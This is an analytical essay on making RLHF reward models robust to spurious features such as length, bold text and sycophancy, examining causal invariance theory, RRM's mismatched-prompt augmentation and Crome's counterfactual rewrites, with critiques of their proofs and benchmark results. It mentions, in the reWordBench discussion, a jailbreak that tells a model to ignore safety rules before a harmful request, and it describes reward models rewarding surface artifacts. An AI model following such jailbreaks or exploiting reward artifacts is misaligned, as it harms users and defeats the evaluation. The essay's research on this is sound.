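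*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) does give a sufficient condition, but for a weaker property. This property requires only that the distribution of predictions stay the same when $Z$ changes, among cases that share certain recorded features. The two-type example has this property as long as content type is not one of those features. The guarantee also needs a known causal graph and an untestable assumption that the recorded values determine the hidden noise behind them. For the graphs of Veitch and colleagues, it also needs $Z$ and $Y$ to be unconfounded, but confounding is one of the main reasons to worry about length. Quinzan and colleagues say that any method claiming to guarantee invariance from observational data needs comparably strong assumptions.

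### What invariance promises on new data

An invariant predictor gives up a feature that helps on data like its training set. Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues says when this sacrifice carries over well to other data. It covers pairs of datasets that share a causal graph and the overall frequency of each label, and differ only in how the confounders are distributed or which cases were selected. Preference pairs meet the requirement on labels automatically, because half of the responses are always chosen. Under squared error or cross-entropy loss, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution is then also the best invariant predictor on the new one, if any of these holds:

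- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, there may be selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The text causes the label, there may be confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and $Y = g(X_Z^\perp) + \tilde g(U) + \xi$, where $U$ is the confounder and the noise $\xi$ averages zero for every value of $X_Z^\perp$.

The best invariant prediction is the average label given $X_Z^\perp$, so the proof only has to show that this average is the same in both datasets. The additive formula prevents a confounder from changing how much quality affects the label. For example, if experts reward accuracy and novices ignore it, the value of accuracy depends on the mix of raters, and a training set with one mix can't reveal the right value for another.

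Bradley–Terry labels violate the additive assumption even without such raters. Suppose the confounder adds 2 to the margin inside the logistic function. This raises the probability of a win from 0.50 to 0.88 when the two responses are equally good, but only from 0.88 to 0.98 when the response is already ahead by 2. The best predicted probabilities therefore depend on how common the confounder is. The ranking, which best-of-N selection uses, is safer because a larger quality gap still means a higher probability of winning however common the confounder is.

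The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other. By Theorem 4.4, the best of them also has the lowest worst-case loss among all predictors if the association is purely spurious and every value of $Z$ occurs with more than one label. This can fail if the association is not purely spurious. For example, if a complete proof appears only in answers that are both good and long, the proof would identify a good answer in every dataset, but a reward invariant to length would have to ignore it.

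These guarantees don't cover biased raters. If new raters care less about length than the old ones did, the causal effect of length on the label has changed, and the theorem holds only when causal relations stay fixed. Anthis and Veitch likewise find no simple conditions under which a fair predictor minimises error when there is measurement error, because the result depends on how the true label becomes the recorded one. In their simulation, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). Lower accuracy on held-out pairs from the same biased raters is therefore weak evidence against an invariant reward model.

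### Which structure preference data has

Raters read two responses before choosing, so the text causes the label. This causal direction suggests the marginal condition, which Wang and colleagues derive from their graph. The graph includes a direct arrow from length to label, but the derivation still holds because the label remains a collider. They also test a conditional version that treats chosen and rejected responses separately. They justify it by developers' interest in generating the chosen kind of response, not by a different graph.

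Both theorems concern one text with one label, but a preference label belongs to a pair of responses. If the theorems were applied strictly, $X$ would be the prompt with both responses, $f(X)$ the margin, and $Z$ an indicator of which response is longer. If the responses were in random order, the marginal condition would require the longer response to get the higher reward exactly as often as the shorter one. Wang and colleagues instead compare the rewards of individual responses across prompts, which is a different requirement and also penalises differences in reward that arise because some prompts attract longer answers than others.

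In other datasets, the label is fixed before the text exists, as when a developer asks a language model for one good answer and one deliberately bad one. Veitch and colleagues treat a well-known inference dataset as anti-causal because its annotators wrote sentences to fit an assigned label. The sycophancy data of Wang and colleagues are partly anti-causal too. The original answers came first, but the experimenters then used the label to decide which one got the agreeing phrase, adding it to the chosen response 80% of the time. If an invariant reward averages 2 for chosen answers and 0 for rejected ones, answers with the phrase average 1.6 and those without it 0.4. That gap would violate the marginal condition but not the conditional one.

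Filtering out pairs to balance length, as Singhal and colleagues did, selects on both label and length. If a confounder also links length to the label, Theorem 3.2 gives no condition for data in which the text causes the label, because its marginal clause applies only without selection and its conditional clause only without confounding.

A more ordinary problem arises when length and accuracy share a cause, such as the writer's knowledge. Suppose 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones are accurate, and the reward is 1 for accuracy and 0 otherwise. Padding an answer would not change its reward, so the reward is invariant to length, yet long answers score higher on average. The marginal condition is then not necessary for invariance, and enforcing it would make the model worse at rewarding accuracy. Veitch and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Their graphs require $X_Z^\perp$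 to be independent of $Z$ apart from the links through the label, and when a common cause breaks that requirement, the method discards too much information. Such a common cause seems more likely than not for length in preference data.

Data from several sources might help to identify the causal structure. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, train a model while measuring how badly it violates the condition for each of three candidate structures. A model can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, but satisfying a wrong one loses predictive information, so training gradually shifts weight to the condition it can meet without that loss. The method needs at least two environments that differ in enough ways, such as preference data from several pools of raters. Its conditions concern the environment rather than a feature of the text. Veitch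 and colleagues warn that these two kinds of condition have different causal meanings even where their formulas coincide, so a developer could not simply treat short and long answers as the environments.

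## Adding responses written for other prompts

A developer can enforce the independence conditions of Veitch and colleagues only for a feature that someone has recorded. RRM, which Liu and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, works without anyone recording or even naming the feature. It pairs responses with prompts they don't answer and labels them as losers or ties. A long, neatly formatted answer can then lose because it answers the wrong question, so length and formatting become less useful for predicting the label.

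The method addresses a weakness of ordinary preference data, which a reward model can fit while making little use of the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) that different examples usually contain different responses, so training can widen the reward margin between preferred and rejected responses by learning about the responses alone. They tested an open reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on pairs from two of its training datasets, replacing each prompt with random others. The margins stayed centred on their original values, so the model tended to prefer the same response even when neither answered the new prompt.

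### Fifteen pairs from three examples

Let $w_i$ and $l_i$ be the chosen and rejected responses to prompt $x_i$. RRM builds its new pairs as follows:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, which gives each example $i$ two random partners, $j$ and $k$.
2. Pool the six responses $w_i, l_i, w_j, l_j, w_k, l_k$ and place every pair of them under prompt $x_i$. Six responses make 15 pairs.
3. Label each pair according to how many of its responses belong to $x_i$:
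   - If both do, keep the human label. This is the original pair, $w_i \succ l_i$.
   - If only one does, it wins. This covers eight pairs, because $w_i$ and $l_i$ each beat $w_j$, $l_j$, $w_k$ and $l_k$.
   - If neither does, label the pair a tie, with a target probability of one half. This covers six pairs: $(w_j, l_j)$, $(w_k, l_k)$, $(w_j, w_k)$, $(l_j, l_k)$, $(w_j, l_k)$ and $(l_j, w_k)$.

The same six responses could also go under $x_j$ and $x_k$, for 45 combinations in all. Liu and colleagues keep only the 15 under $x_i$ for simplicity, and every example serves as $i$ in turn anyway. A shuffle can pair an example with itself, but on average this happens to only one example per shuffle, regardless of dataset size.

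The labels come from the two independence statements that hold under $\mathcal{H}_0$, the hypothesis that artifacts do not affect preference. The tie between $w_j$ and $l_j$ keeps both texts and changes only the prompt. Raters chose $w_j$ under $x_j$, but neither response is better under $x_i$, so the change in label must come from the prompt. In the pairs where $w_i$ beats four mismatched responses, the label stays the same while the losing text and its artifacts change.

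A shuffle only reorders the dataset, so each example also serves as a partner exactly twice. Each chosen response therefore wins five pairs, loses four and ties six, while each rejected response wins four, loses five and ties six. In the original data, each chosen response won its only pair.

This makes ignoring the prompt a poor strategy. When a pair combines responses from two different examples, each response is equally likely to be the one written for the prompt shown, so a model that ignores the prompt will be right on half of these pairs. Even a model that had memorised every human choice would be right, on average, on only five of the nine pairs that have a winner (56%), compared with 100% in the original data. This limit is the best argument for the method because it applies to every context-free artifact, including those nobody has identified.

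### Diluting an artifact

To see how the pooling weakens one artifact, suppose bold text appears in 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones, independently of each other. In an original pair, the probability that only the chosen response has bold text is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, and the probability that only the rejected response does is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. When exactly one response has bold text, it therefore wins $0.36/0.52 = 69\%$ of the time. The table gives the same calculation for all nine pairs that have a winner.

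| Winner | Loser | Number of pairs | Share won by the bold response when only one is bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, on topic | Rejected, on topic | 1 | 69% |
| Chosen, on topic | Chosen, off topic | 2 | 50% |
| Chosen, on topic | Rejected, off topic | 2 | 69% |
| Rejected, on topic | Chosen, off topic | 2 | 31% |
| Rejected, on topic | Rejected, off topic | 2 | 50% |
| All nine | | 9 | 52% |

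The eight new pairs balance exactly, and the original pair leaves the total slightly in favour of bold. If boldness were a model's only input, the bonus that minimised its loss would fall from $\log(0.36/0.16) = 0.81$ on the original pairs to $\log(2.36/2.16) = 0.09$ on all nine. Adding the six ties would lower it further, to 0.05.

### Keeping the pairs that a first model gets wrong

The method produces 14 new pairs for each of 700,000 examples, or 9.8 million in total. Liu and colleagues expected most of them to be too easy to be useful. They trained an ordinary reward model on the original pairs, ran it on a random half of the new ones, and kept each new pair for which the model's probability differed from the target (1, 0 or 0.5) by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million pairs, which they added to the originals for a training set of 2.4 million.

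The filter drops a pair with a winner if the first model assigns the right response a probability above 0.8. It drops a tie if the model assigns each response a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. In log-odds, the scale of a Bradley–Terry model's margin, these limits are 1.39 for a winner and ±0.85 for a tie.

Most pairs of an on-topic and an off-topic response are probably easy to rank. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used seven released reward models to score responses under their own prompts and under four random ones. The models gave 88% to 99% of the responses their highest score under the right prompt. This is consistent with the finding of Mao and colleagues, because if a wrong prompt lowers the scores of both responses by the same amount, the margin between them doesn't change. A typical reward model can thus give off-topic answers lower scores and still rank two of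 them by length or formatting. If so, the filter would discard most of the mixed pairs and keep many of the ties.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that scores fell less when the wrong prompt asked for a related task. RRM draws mismatched responses at random from the whole dataset, so few of them were written for related tasks. Most of the new pairs test whether a response is about the right subject, which is much easier than testing whether it does exactly what the user asked.

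The filter also changes the balance of artifacts. In the bold-text example, suppose the first model adds 1 to a response's score for being on topic and 0.81 for being bold. When a plain on-topic response is paired with a bold off-topic one, the model gives the on-topic response only a 0.55 probability of being preferred, so the filter keeps the pair. When the on-topic response is the bold one, the probability is 0.86 and the filter drops the pair. As a result, in every remaining pair of an on-topic and an off-topic response where only one is bold, the bold response is the rejected one. Ties that differ only in boldness narrowly miss the threshold, since the model gives the bold response a 0.69 probability of being preferred.

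The filter thus targets whatever the first model wrongly learned, without anyone having to identify it. It could also overcorrect, so that a model learns to penalise bold text. With these invented numbers, and half of the new pairs scored, the bold response would win only 24% of the final pairs that have a winner and differ in boldness.

The response lengths Liu and colleagues report fit this account. In the original data, the chosen response was longer in 60% of pairs, mostly because of three sources that supply more than half of the examples. In the final training set, chosen responses were longer about as often as they were shorter, and were slightly shorter on average. Pooling alone can't explain this. The longer response would still win 51% of the pairs that have a winner, because the eight new pairs are balanced and the original pair favours length. The extra shift must come from the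 filter, which keeps pairs in which a short relevant answer beats a long irrelevant one.

The published comparisons don't separate the effect of the filter from that of the pooling. RRM also trains on 3.4 times as many examples as the ordinary model, which at 128 pairs per update means about 18,750 updates instead of 5,500. Liu and colleagues found that one pass through the data was best for reward models, so more passes through the original pairs would probably not have helped the ordinary model, which makes the difference in updates less of a concern.

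### Does the augmented data remove the arrow?

Liu and colleagues claim a stronger effect than dilution. Their Proposition 3.2 states that if a reward model trains on both the original and the new pairs, the causal graph has no arrow from the artifact $A$ to the label $C$. They prove this by contradiction. An arrow would violate the two independence statements, $A \perp C \mid (Y_1, Y_2)$ and $A \perp C \mid S$, but the new pairs satisfy both.

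The proof does not establish this, because it considers only the new pairs. The original pairs stay in the training set with their old labels, and adding examples can't change why raters chose as they did. Among pairs in which both responses are on topic and only one is bold, the bold response still wins 69% of the time. If raters like bold text for its own sake, bold responses will also win more often among pairs of equal quality, so $A \perp C \mid S$ is still false. The other statement doesn't help, because it holds for an artifact like boldness whatever the raters do.

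A reward model can in fact fit the augmented data and keep its whole bias. Let $T(x,y)$ be 1 if the response is on topic and 0 otherwise, let $B(y)$ be 1 if it is bold and 0 otherwise, and consider the reward

$$r(x,y) = T(x,y)\,\big(10 + 0.81\,B(y)\big).$$

This reward fits all three kinds of label:

- An on-topic response beats an off-topic one by at least 10, which is a probability above 0.9999.
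- Two off-topic responses both score 0, so each has a probability of one half.
- Between two on-topic responses, a bold one beats a plain one with probability 0.69, as in the original data.

If the model had no better evidence of quality, adding the bonus would lower this reward's loss on the augmented data. In use, the reward would be as biased as before, because the candidate responses to a prompt are nearly always on topic. More shuffles would not help, because they would add only pairs that this reward already fits.

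Whether RRM works therefore depends on which reward functions are easy for the network to learn. The biased reward above needs an interaction, because boldness counts only when a response is on topic. A simpler network might add the two effects, as in $r = 10\,T + b\,B$. Mixed pairs would then have almost no influence on $b$, since the topic term already determines which response scores higher. The original pairs would pull $b$ towards 0.81 and the ties would pull it towards zero. With all 15 pairs and no filter, the best value would be 0.11. So the calculation that gave 52% applies to a model that can't distinguish on-topic responses from off-topic ones. Once a model can distinguish them, its bias depends mainly on the ties and on the mixed pairs that are still difficult for it.

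One reason for optimism about the interaction is that training might not produce a complicated rule for a small gain, and in the example the bonus lowers the average loss on original pairs by only 0.04. But a large language model can represent such a rule, and the results of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski suggest that it already contains much of the information about topic that the rule requires.

Only a test in which all the responses are on topic can settle the question. Liu and colleagues ran one by planting an opening phrase in the training data, and RRM chose responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. They also found that leaving out the ties made little difference to language models trained with the reward, so the difficult mixed pairs may contribute more than the additive example suggests.

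### Rejected answers as winners

In four of the eight mixed pairs, the winner is a response that human raters rejected. Liu and colleagues assume that this response is an acceptable answer to its prompt, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. The assumption is reasonable for most of their data. If someone asks how to descale a kettle, the worse of two attempts to answer is more useful than a good essay about the French Revolution.

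The assumption is least reliable when the rejected response is harmful. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one gives instructions. RRM trains the reward model to prefer those instructions to an unrelated response, such as a lasagne recipe. It also pairs the refusal with the instructions under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie, although a developer would presumably still want the refusal to win. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems in an appendix. They suggest removing pairs whose winner gets a low score from a safety model, or having a language model check the new labels against rules about safety, style and factuality.

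A mismatched response can occasionally be the better answer. "I can't help with that" is a good reply to many harmful requests, so a refusal taken from another example may suit the burglary prompt. RRM would still label it the rejected response when it is paired with the instructions. These labeling errors should be rare because the other example is chosen at random and PKU-SafeRLHF, the one source devoted to safety, contributed only about 27,000 pairs.

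A wrong solution to the user's maths problem and a correct solution to a different problem are both useless to the user, so it isn't obvious that RRM should label the wrong one as better. The ties may do more harm. If a correct and an incorrect solution to problem $j$ appear under problem $i$, RRM labels them equal, even if the incorrect one contains an arithmetic slip that anyone could spot without seeing the problem. As with fluency, this trains the model to disregard part of what makes an answer good.

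Dropping the pairs in which a rejected response wins would undo much of the balancing. In the bold-text example, these pairs are the only ones in which the bold response wins less than half the time. Without them, the bold response would win 62% of the pairs that have a winner and differ in boldness, instead of 52%. RRM needs the doubtful labels because they show the model that responses of the kind raters rejected can also win. A safety filter that removed only a few of these pairs would undo much less of the balancing.

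### Results on RewardBench

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google language model with about nine billion parameters. They trained two pairwise preference models from it, one on the original 700,000 pairs and one on the 2.4 million. The data came from eight public sources. The largest was UltraFeedback, followed by UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems. The table shows both models' percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

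| Category | Ordinary model | RRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 | −1.26 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 | +14.03 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 | +5.36 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 | −3.96 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 | +3.54 |

Chat Hard accounts for most of the improvement. *CDRRM* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports that this category has 456 pairs, so RRM ranked 299 of them correctly and the ordinary model ranked 235, barely better than guessing. The average weights all four categories equally, so the 64 additional correct pairs add 3.5 points to it. The changes in the other three categories almost cancel out.

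The gain is real, but it may not show that RRM's scores are unaffected by artifacts. Lambert and colleagues took most of Chat Hard from LLMBar, a benchmark in which many rejected answers are polished responses to a different instruction. RRM's mixed pairs train it to detect this kind of mismatch between prompt and response. The reward with the hidden bonus for bold text could also do well on such items if it detected that the rejected answer was off topic.

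The improvement on Safety suggests that harmful winners did little damage at this scale. With the smaller Gemma-2-2b-it, RRM hardly changed Safety (72.70% to 72.71%). It raised the average by 1.24 points to 72.25%, again mainly because Chat Hard rose from 42.54% to 49.01%, which is still slightly below chance.

Reasoning accuracy fell with both models. For the larger one, the share of wrong rankings rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that context-free artifacts have less influence on maths and coding, where developers could check answers against a known solution instead of using a reward model. That would explain why RRM didn't improve the results, but not why it made them worse. Their explanation for the smaller model's 2.2-point loss is more convincing. They suspect that reasoning is partly context-free, so RRM discards useful evidence, as it does when correct and incorrect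 solutions are treated as tied.

Some of the loss may come from the formatting difference that Wu and colleagues found in RewardBench's maths items. A model that stopped relying on format would score lower on those items without becoming worse at judging mathematics.

Later experiments suggest that the loss on Reasoning depends on the training data or the base model. Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on UltraFeedback alone, as a baseline for Crome. Compared with the ordinary reward model, it scored 7 to 13 points higher on Chat Hard in all six of their set-ups, and lower on Reasoning in only one. Their data did not include UltraInteract, which supplied roughly a fifth of the pairs in the original experiment. That would fit the explanation based on ties, since fewer of the tied responses would be solutions to reasoning problems.

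## Rewriting answers to change one quality at a time

In every pair that RRM adds, at least one response belongs to a different prompt, so the new pairs contain little information about what makes one relevant answer better than another. Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, supplies that information. It uses a language model to rewrite an existing answer so that it is better or worse in a single respect. The original and the rewrite answer the same prompt in much the same style, and the instruction to the rewriter determines which one should be preferred.

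### From one pair to ten rewrites

Crome starts from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. An oracle LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, produces the new data in these steps:

1. *Attributes.* The oracle reads the prompt and both answers, then names five "mutually exclusive" attributes for judging them, with importance scores that add up to 1.
2. *Elements.* For each attribute, it lists five concrete things that would raise or lower it in an answer to this prompt.
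3. *Rewrites.* It improves the rejected answer on each attribute in turn and worsens the chosen answer on each, which makes ten rewrites per pair. The instructions ask for a large change in the attribute and no change in anything else.
4. *Labels.* An improved answer beats the rejected answer it came from, and a chosen answer beats its worsened version.
5. *Verification.* A language model compares each rewrite with its source and passes it only if the attribute clearly changed and nothing else did.
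6. *Filtering.* As in RRM, Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, with the same threshold of 0.2.

Crome also matches pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, with unrelated prompts and labels them ties. The rewrites and ties total about 20 new pairs per original pair, and roughly one in eight passes verification and filtering. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original, close to RRM's ratio.

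The training loss does not use the importance scores, so a pair that differs in a minor attribute counts as much as one that differs in the most important attribute.

Srivastava and colleagues estimate that the 600,000 rewrites cost about $120, compared with $300 for training RRM on eight A100 processors for 15 hours. At the price they quote, $120 covers about 500 output tokens per rewrite. The estimate excludes the tokens that the oracle reads, and it seems low for a process that also generates attribute lists, reasoning and verdicts. But even at several times the price, the rewrites would cost far less than human labels.

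### The table about global warming

The oracle rewrote the answers to the request for a table about global warming, changing one quality at a time from among accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Both original answers are tables that name greenhouse gases and changes in land use. The chosen answer explains that the gases trap heat. The rejected answer omits this and ends with "See Table 1 for additional information", although there is no other table.

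The oracle worsened the chosen answer's accuracy by writing that the gases "make the sky brighter", that cleared land becomes "smoother", and that global warming has one major cause. It worsened completeness by emptying both description cells. It worsened conciseness by adding padding such as "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!" The better answer is therefore the longer one in the completeness pair and the shorter one in the conciseness pair, so a reward model can't rank both pairs correctly by length alone.

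The improvements to the rejected answer are less cleanly separated. The accuracy upgrade adds that greenhouse gases trap heat, that darker surfaces absorb more sunlight, and that reduced evaporation contributes to warming. It lengthens the two descriptions from 49 words to 87 and removes the stray reference to Table 1. Nothing in the original descriptions was false, so the rewrite mostly improves completeness. The lists of elements already overlap, since explaining how each cause leads to warming counts towards accuracy, completeness and clarity. The completeness and clarity upgrades insert the same sentence about trapped heat. Under conciseness, the oracle lists "omission of essential details or context" as an improvement.

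The verifier passed four of the five upgrades, including the one for accuracy. It rejected the conciseness upgrade, which kept both descriptions word for word and deleted the table's header row. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless use a conciseness upgrade of this answer as one of their two main examples of a causal augmentation.

Poor separation of attributes doesn't make the labels wrong. An answer that explains why the gases cause warming is better than one that doesn't, whichever attribute the improvement is attributed to. The oracle's task is also easier than a judge's, because it only has to change one answer in a known direction rather than decide which of two unrelated answers is better.

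However, no step checks the original answers. The chosen answer states that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more, and it wins all five of its pairs.

### What a rewrite shows about a spurious feature

Suppose a rewrite improves an answer's accuracy without changing its bold text. Any bonus the reward model gives for bold text then cancels out of the margin between the two answers' scores, so training on the pair does not directly reduce that bonus.

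These pairs help indirectly, by training the model to recognise accuracy so that it relies less on bold text as a sign of it. This works if accuracy and bold text occur together only because they share a cause, such as a careful writer. If the raters like bold text for its own sake, training on the original pairs still teaches the model to give it a bonus, even if the model recognises quality perfectly. Crome relies on the ties to deal with that case.

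The filter may also help, for the same reason as in RRM. If the ordinary reward model favours longer answers, it will be more confident about upgrades that lengthen an answer than about those that shorten it, so the filter will tend to keep pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

The design also balances out an artifact of the method itself, the oracle's writing style. The rewritten text is the preferred answer in every upgrade pair and the rejected one in every degradation pair, so before verification and filtering, a reward model that simply preferred Gemini's prose would be right only half the time.

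### The theorem in the preprint

The 2025 preprint by Srivastava and colleagues contains a theorem about why such rewrites should work when the spurious features are numerous and unknown. Each answer has $k$ causal attributes $C_i$ and $\ell$ spurious ones $S_j$, and each attribute is either $+1$ or $-1$. The true reward is

$$R^* = \sum_i \theta_i C_i + \sum_{i<i'} \theta_{ii'}\, C_i C_{i'},$$

and most of these coefficients are zero. The reward model fits a quadratic polynomial in all the attributes, causal and spurious, without being told which is which. With 5 causal and 100 spurious attributes, that polynomial has 5,565 terms, of which at most 15 belong to the true reward.

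An ideal rewrite flips one causal attribute and changes nothing else. Every term that does not contain this attribute then cancels out of the difference between the two answers. If $\alpha$ denotes the fitted coefficients of causal terms and $\gamma$ those of products of a causal and a spurious attribute, what remains is

$$\frac{\Delta \hat R}{\Delta C_i} = \alpha_i + \sum_{i' \neq i} \alpha_{ii'}\, C_{i'} + \sum_j \gamma_{ij}\, S_j.$$

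In the example, the 5,050 terms made only of spurious attributes disappear. The remaining problem is to find a few non-zero coefficients among many candidates. Sparse regression can do this with a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, provided that the candidates are not too strongly correlated with one another. The theorem considers all the coefficients that fit the rewrites exactly and picks the set with the smallest sum of absolute values. It bounds the error with high probability by

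$$\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_2 \le c\, \|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1 \left(\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8 \log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of rewrites and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains the true coefficients that remain after one sets aside the largest few, up to a number proportional to $k$. If the number of spurious attributes rises from a thousand to a million, the logarithm roughly doubles, so doubling the number of rewrites keeps the second term the same. This is an attractive result because nobody needs to list the spurious attributes.

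The theorem doesn't show that Crome prevents the most familiar failure, a reward model that favors longer answers. The rewrites provide no information about a plain bonus for a spurious attribute such as length, because that bonus is one of the terms that cancel. The theorem sets the bonus to zero only because its fitting rule prefers small coefficients. Crome doesn't use that rule. It trains a neural network on the rewrites together with the original pairs, and the original pairs do reward such a bonus.

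The proof sets aside fewer than $k/80$ coefficients, which is none for the five attributes Crome uses. With $k = 5$ and the proof's value of $c = 4\sqrt{2}$, the bound is at least 4.5 times the sum of the absolute values of all the true coefficients, so it is larger than the error from estimating every coefficient as zero.

One step of the proof also fails when $k$ is large. The proof requires each feature's average square to be close to 1 and the average product of any two features to be close to 0, within about $4/k$. But each attribute changes in only one rewrite out of $k$, so its average square is about $4/k$. Rescaling the features would fix this, but the average products would then no longer shrink as $k$ grows. For example, if a spurious attribute equals $+1$ in 90% of answers, changes in its product with a causal attribute have a correlation of 0.8 with changes in the causal attribute,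 for every $k$. Sparse regression may still recover the right coefficients under milder conditions, but this proof doesn't establish that.

In the conference version, Srivastava and colleagues omit the theorem, keep a short remark about the size of the error, and list formal guarantees as future work. They also describe the method more cautiously. In the June 2025 abstract, they described Crome as grounded in an explicit causal model, but they now call it inspired by one and define the attributes as those that are causally relevant or that "the oracle deems to be" so.

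### When clarity changes length

The spurious terms cancel only if no spurious attribute is an effect of a causal one. The preprint assumes this, but the assumption is doubtful. Srivastava and colleagues give the length of a response "changing with clarity" as an example of what the ties are for, so part of their method is for a situation that their theorem rules out.

The conflict affects the conclusion. Suppose that every clarity upgrade also turns a short answer into a long one, so that $C$ and $S$ always flip together. The rewards $\theta C$ and $\theta S$ then fit the rewrites equally well, and their coefficients have the same absolute sum, so the theorem's fitting rule doesn't favor either one. Liu and colleagues proved that this ambiguity arises in ordinary preference data when quality and an artifact move together, but here the rewriting would have created it.

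In practice, the variety of attributes helps, because some upgrades lengthen an answer and others shorten it. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the difference in length between the winner and the loser in each pair, and found that the differences cluster more tightly around zero for the rewrites than for the original pairs, with no marked shift towards longer winners. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mini rate answers for sycophancy from 1 to 5, and the upgrades scored about as low as the rejected answers they came from. Length and flattery are therefore unlikely to be serious side effects on average, but these checks can't detect a feature that nobody thought to measure, which is the kind Crome is supposed to handle.

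### Reward-model results

The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench for reward models trained from Gemma-2-9B-it on UltraFeedback. Each number is the mean of three training runs.

| Design | Method | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
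| Pairwise | Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |
| Bradley–Terry | Ordinary | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
| Bradley–Terry | RRM | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Bradley–Terry | Crome | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

In the pairwise design, Crome's average is 5.3 points higher than RRM's. This lead is not noise, since the standard deviation between runs is about 0.1 for both. Safety contributes 3.1 of those points and Reasoning 1.8. In the Bradley–Terry design, Crome leads only because of Safety, and RRM is ahead by a point on average across the other three categories.

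Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B in both designs. In all six set-ups, Crome beat RRM on Safety, on Reasoning and on the average, where its lead ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points. It lost on Chat in five set-ups and on Chat Hard in three. A plausible cause of the Chat Hard losses is that RRM's mixed pairs train it to spot the off-topic answers common in that category. Crome has no such pairs because it labels irrelevant answers only as ties.

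Pairwise Crome was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs (74.0% against 74.6%). A small loss there is to be expected if the new pairs make the model rely less on features that help only on UltraFeedback.

reWordBench tests more directly whether a reward model relies on surface features. The original data were not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from its description, with 23 transformations. Pairwise accuracy averaged 59.97% for the ordinary model, 64.68% for RRM and 73.07% for Crome. Other tables in the paper give 63.92% for RRM and 72.71% for Crome, presumably from different runs, but the gap is 8 to 9 points whichever figures one compares.

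Crome did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 transformations, but three of them accounted for about 60% of the total gain. Those three put a known jailbreak (an instruction to ignore safety rules) in front of a harmful request, and Crome led by 51, 50 and 28 points. On the other 20, it led by an average of 4.1 points.

The best evidence that Crome relies less on an artifact is that it beat RRM by 24.5 points when the answer formats in maths items were swapped. Its accuracy on the unaltered Reasoning items also rose, so it seems to have relied less on format without losing its ability to evaluate the mathematics.

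Crome's worst result was on appended code, where it scored 31.1 points below RRM. This test pastes the wrong program after the right one and the right program after the wrong one. The pasted code never runs because the first program has already returned its result. A model that penalizes faults anywhere in an answer might do badly here, since both answers now contain the same faulty code. But on the same test, Crome was 0.6 points ahead of RRM in the Bradley–Terry design and about 20 points ahead in the pairwise design with Qwen2.5-7B. Because the results vary this much between setups, a large loss or gain on a single transformation shouldn't carry much weight.

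To test for length bias, Srivastava and colleagues selected RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was shorter. On the 761 pairs where it was at least 100 tokens shorter, the ordinary model was right 63.54% of the time, RRM 67.74% and Crome 83.24%. Results were nearly the same for minimum gaps of 20 and 50 tokens. Part of Crome's large improvement may be the Safety gain measured again, since a refusal is usually much shorter than a set of harmful instructions. A breakdown by category would show how much of the improvement remains on other topics.

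RewardBench 2 gives a more mixed picture.

| Domain | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.74 | 55.79 | 65.26 |
| Precise instruction following | 33.75 | 37.50 | 31.87 |
| Maths | 63.93 | 66.12 | 61.75 |
| Safety | 54.89 | 57.33 | 66.67 |
| Focus | 58.59 | 75.15 | 73.94 |
| Ties | 77.94 | 79.90 | 81.86 |
| Overall | 57.97 | 61.97 | 63.56 |

Crome clearly beats RRM on factuality and safety, the qualities that an oracle can most easily put into a rewrite. On precise instruction following and maths, it scores below both RRM and the ordinary model. These two domains have only 160 and 183 prompts, and Crome trails RRM by nine prompts in one and eight in the other. Still, the maths result is a reason to doubt that the 7-point gain on RewardBench's Reasoning category reflects a general improvement in judging mathematics.

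### A causal method or a knowledgeable oracle?

Gemini 2.0 Flash is much more capable than Gemma-2-9B. When it corrects an explanation or writes a plausible falsehood, it adds some of its knowledge to the training data. Crome might therefore work because of its causal design, or because any use of Gemini's knowledge would have helped. Srivastava and colleagues ran four tests that bear on this.

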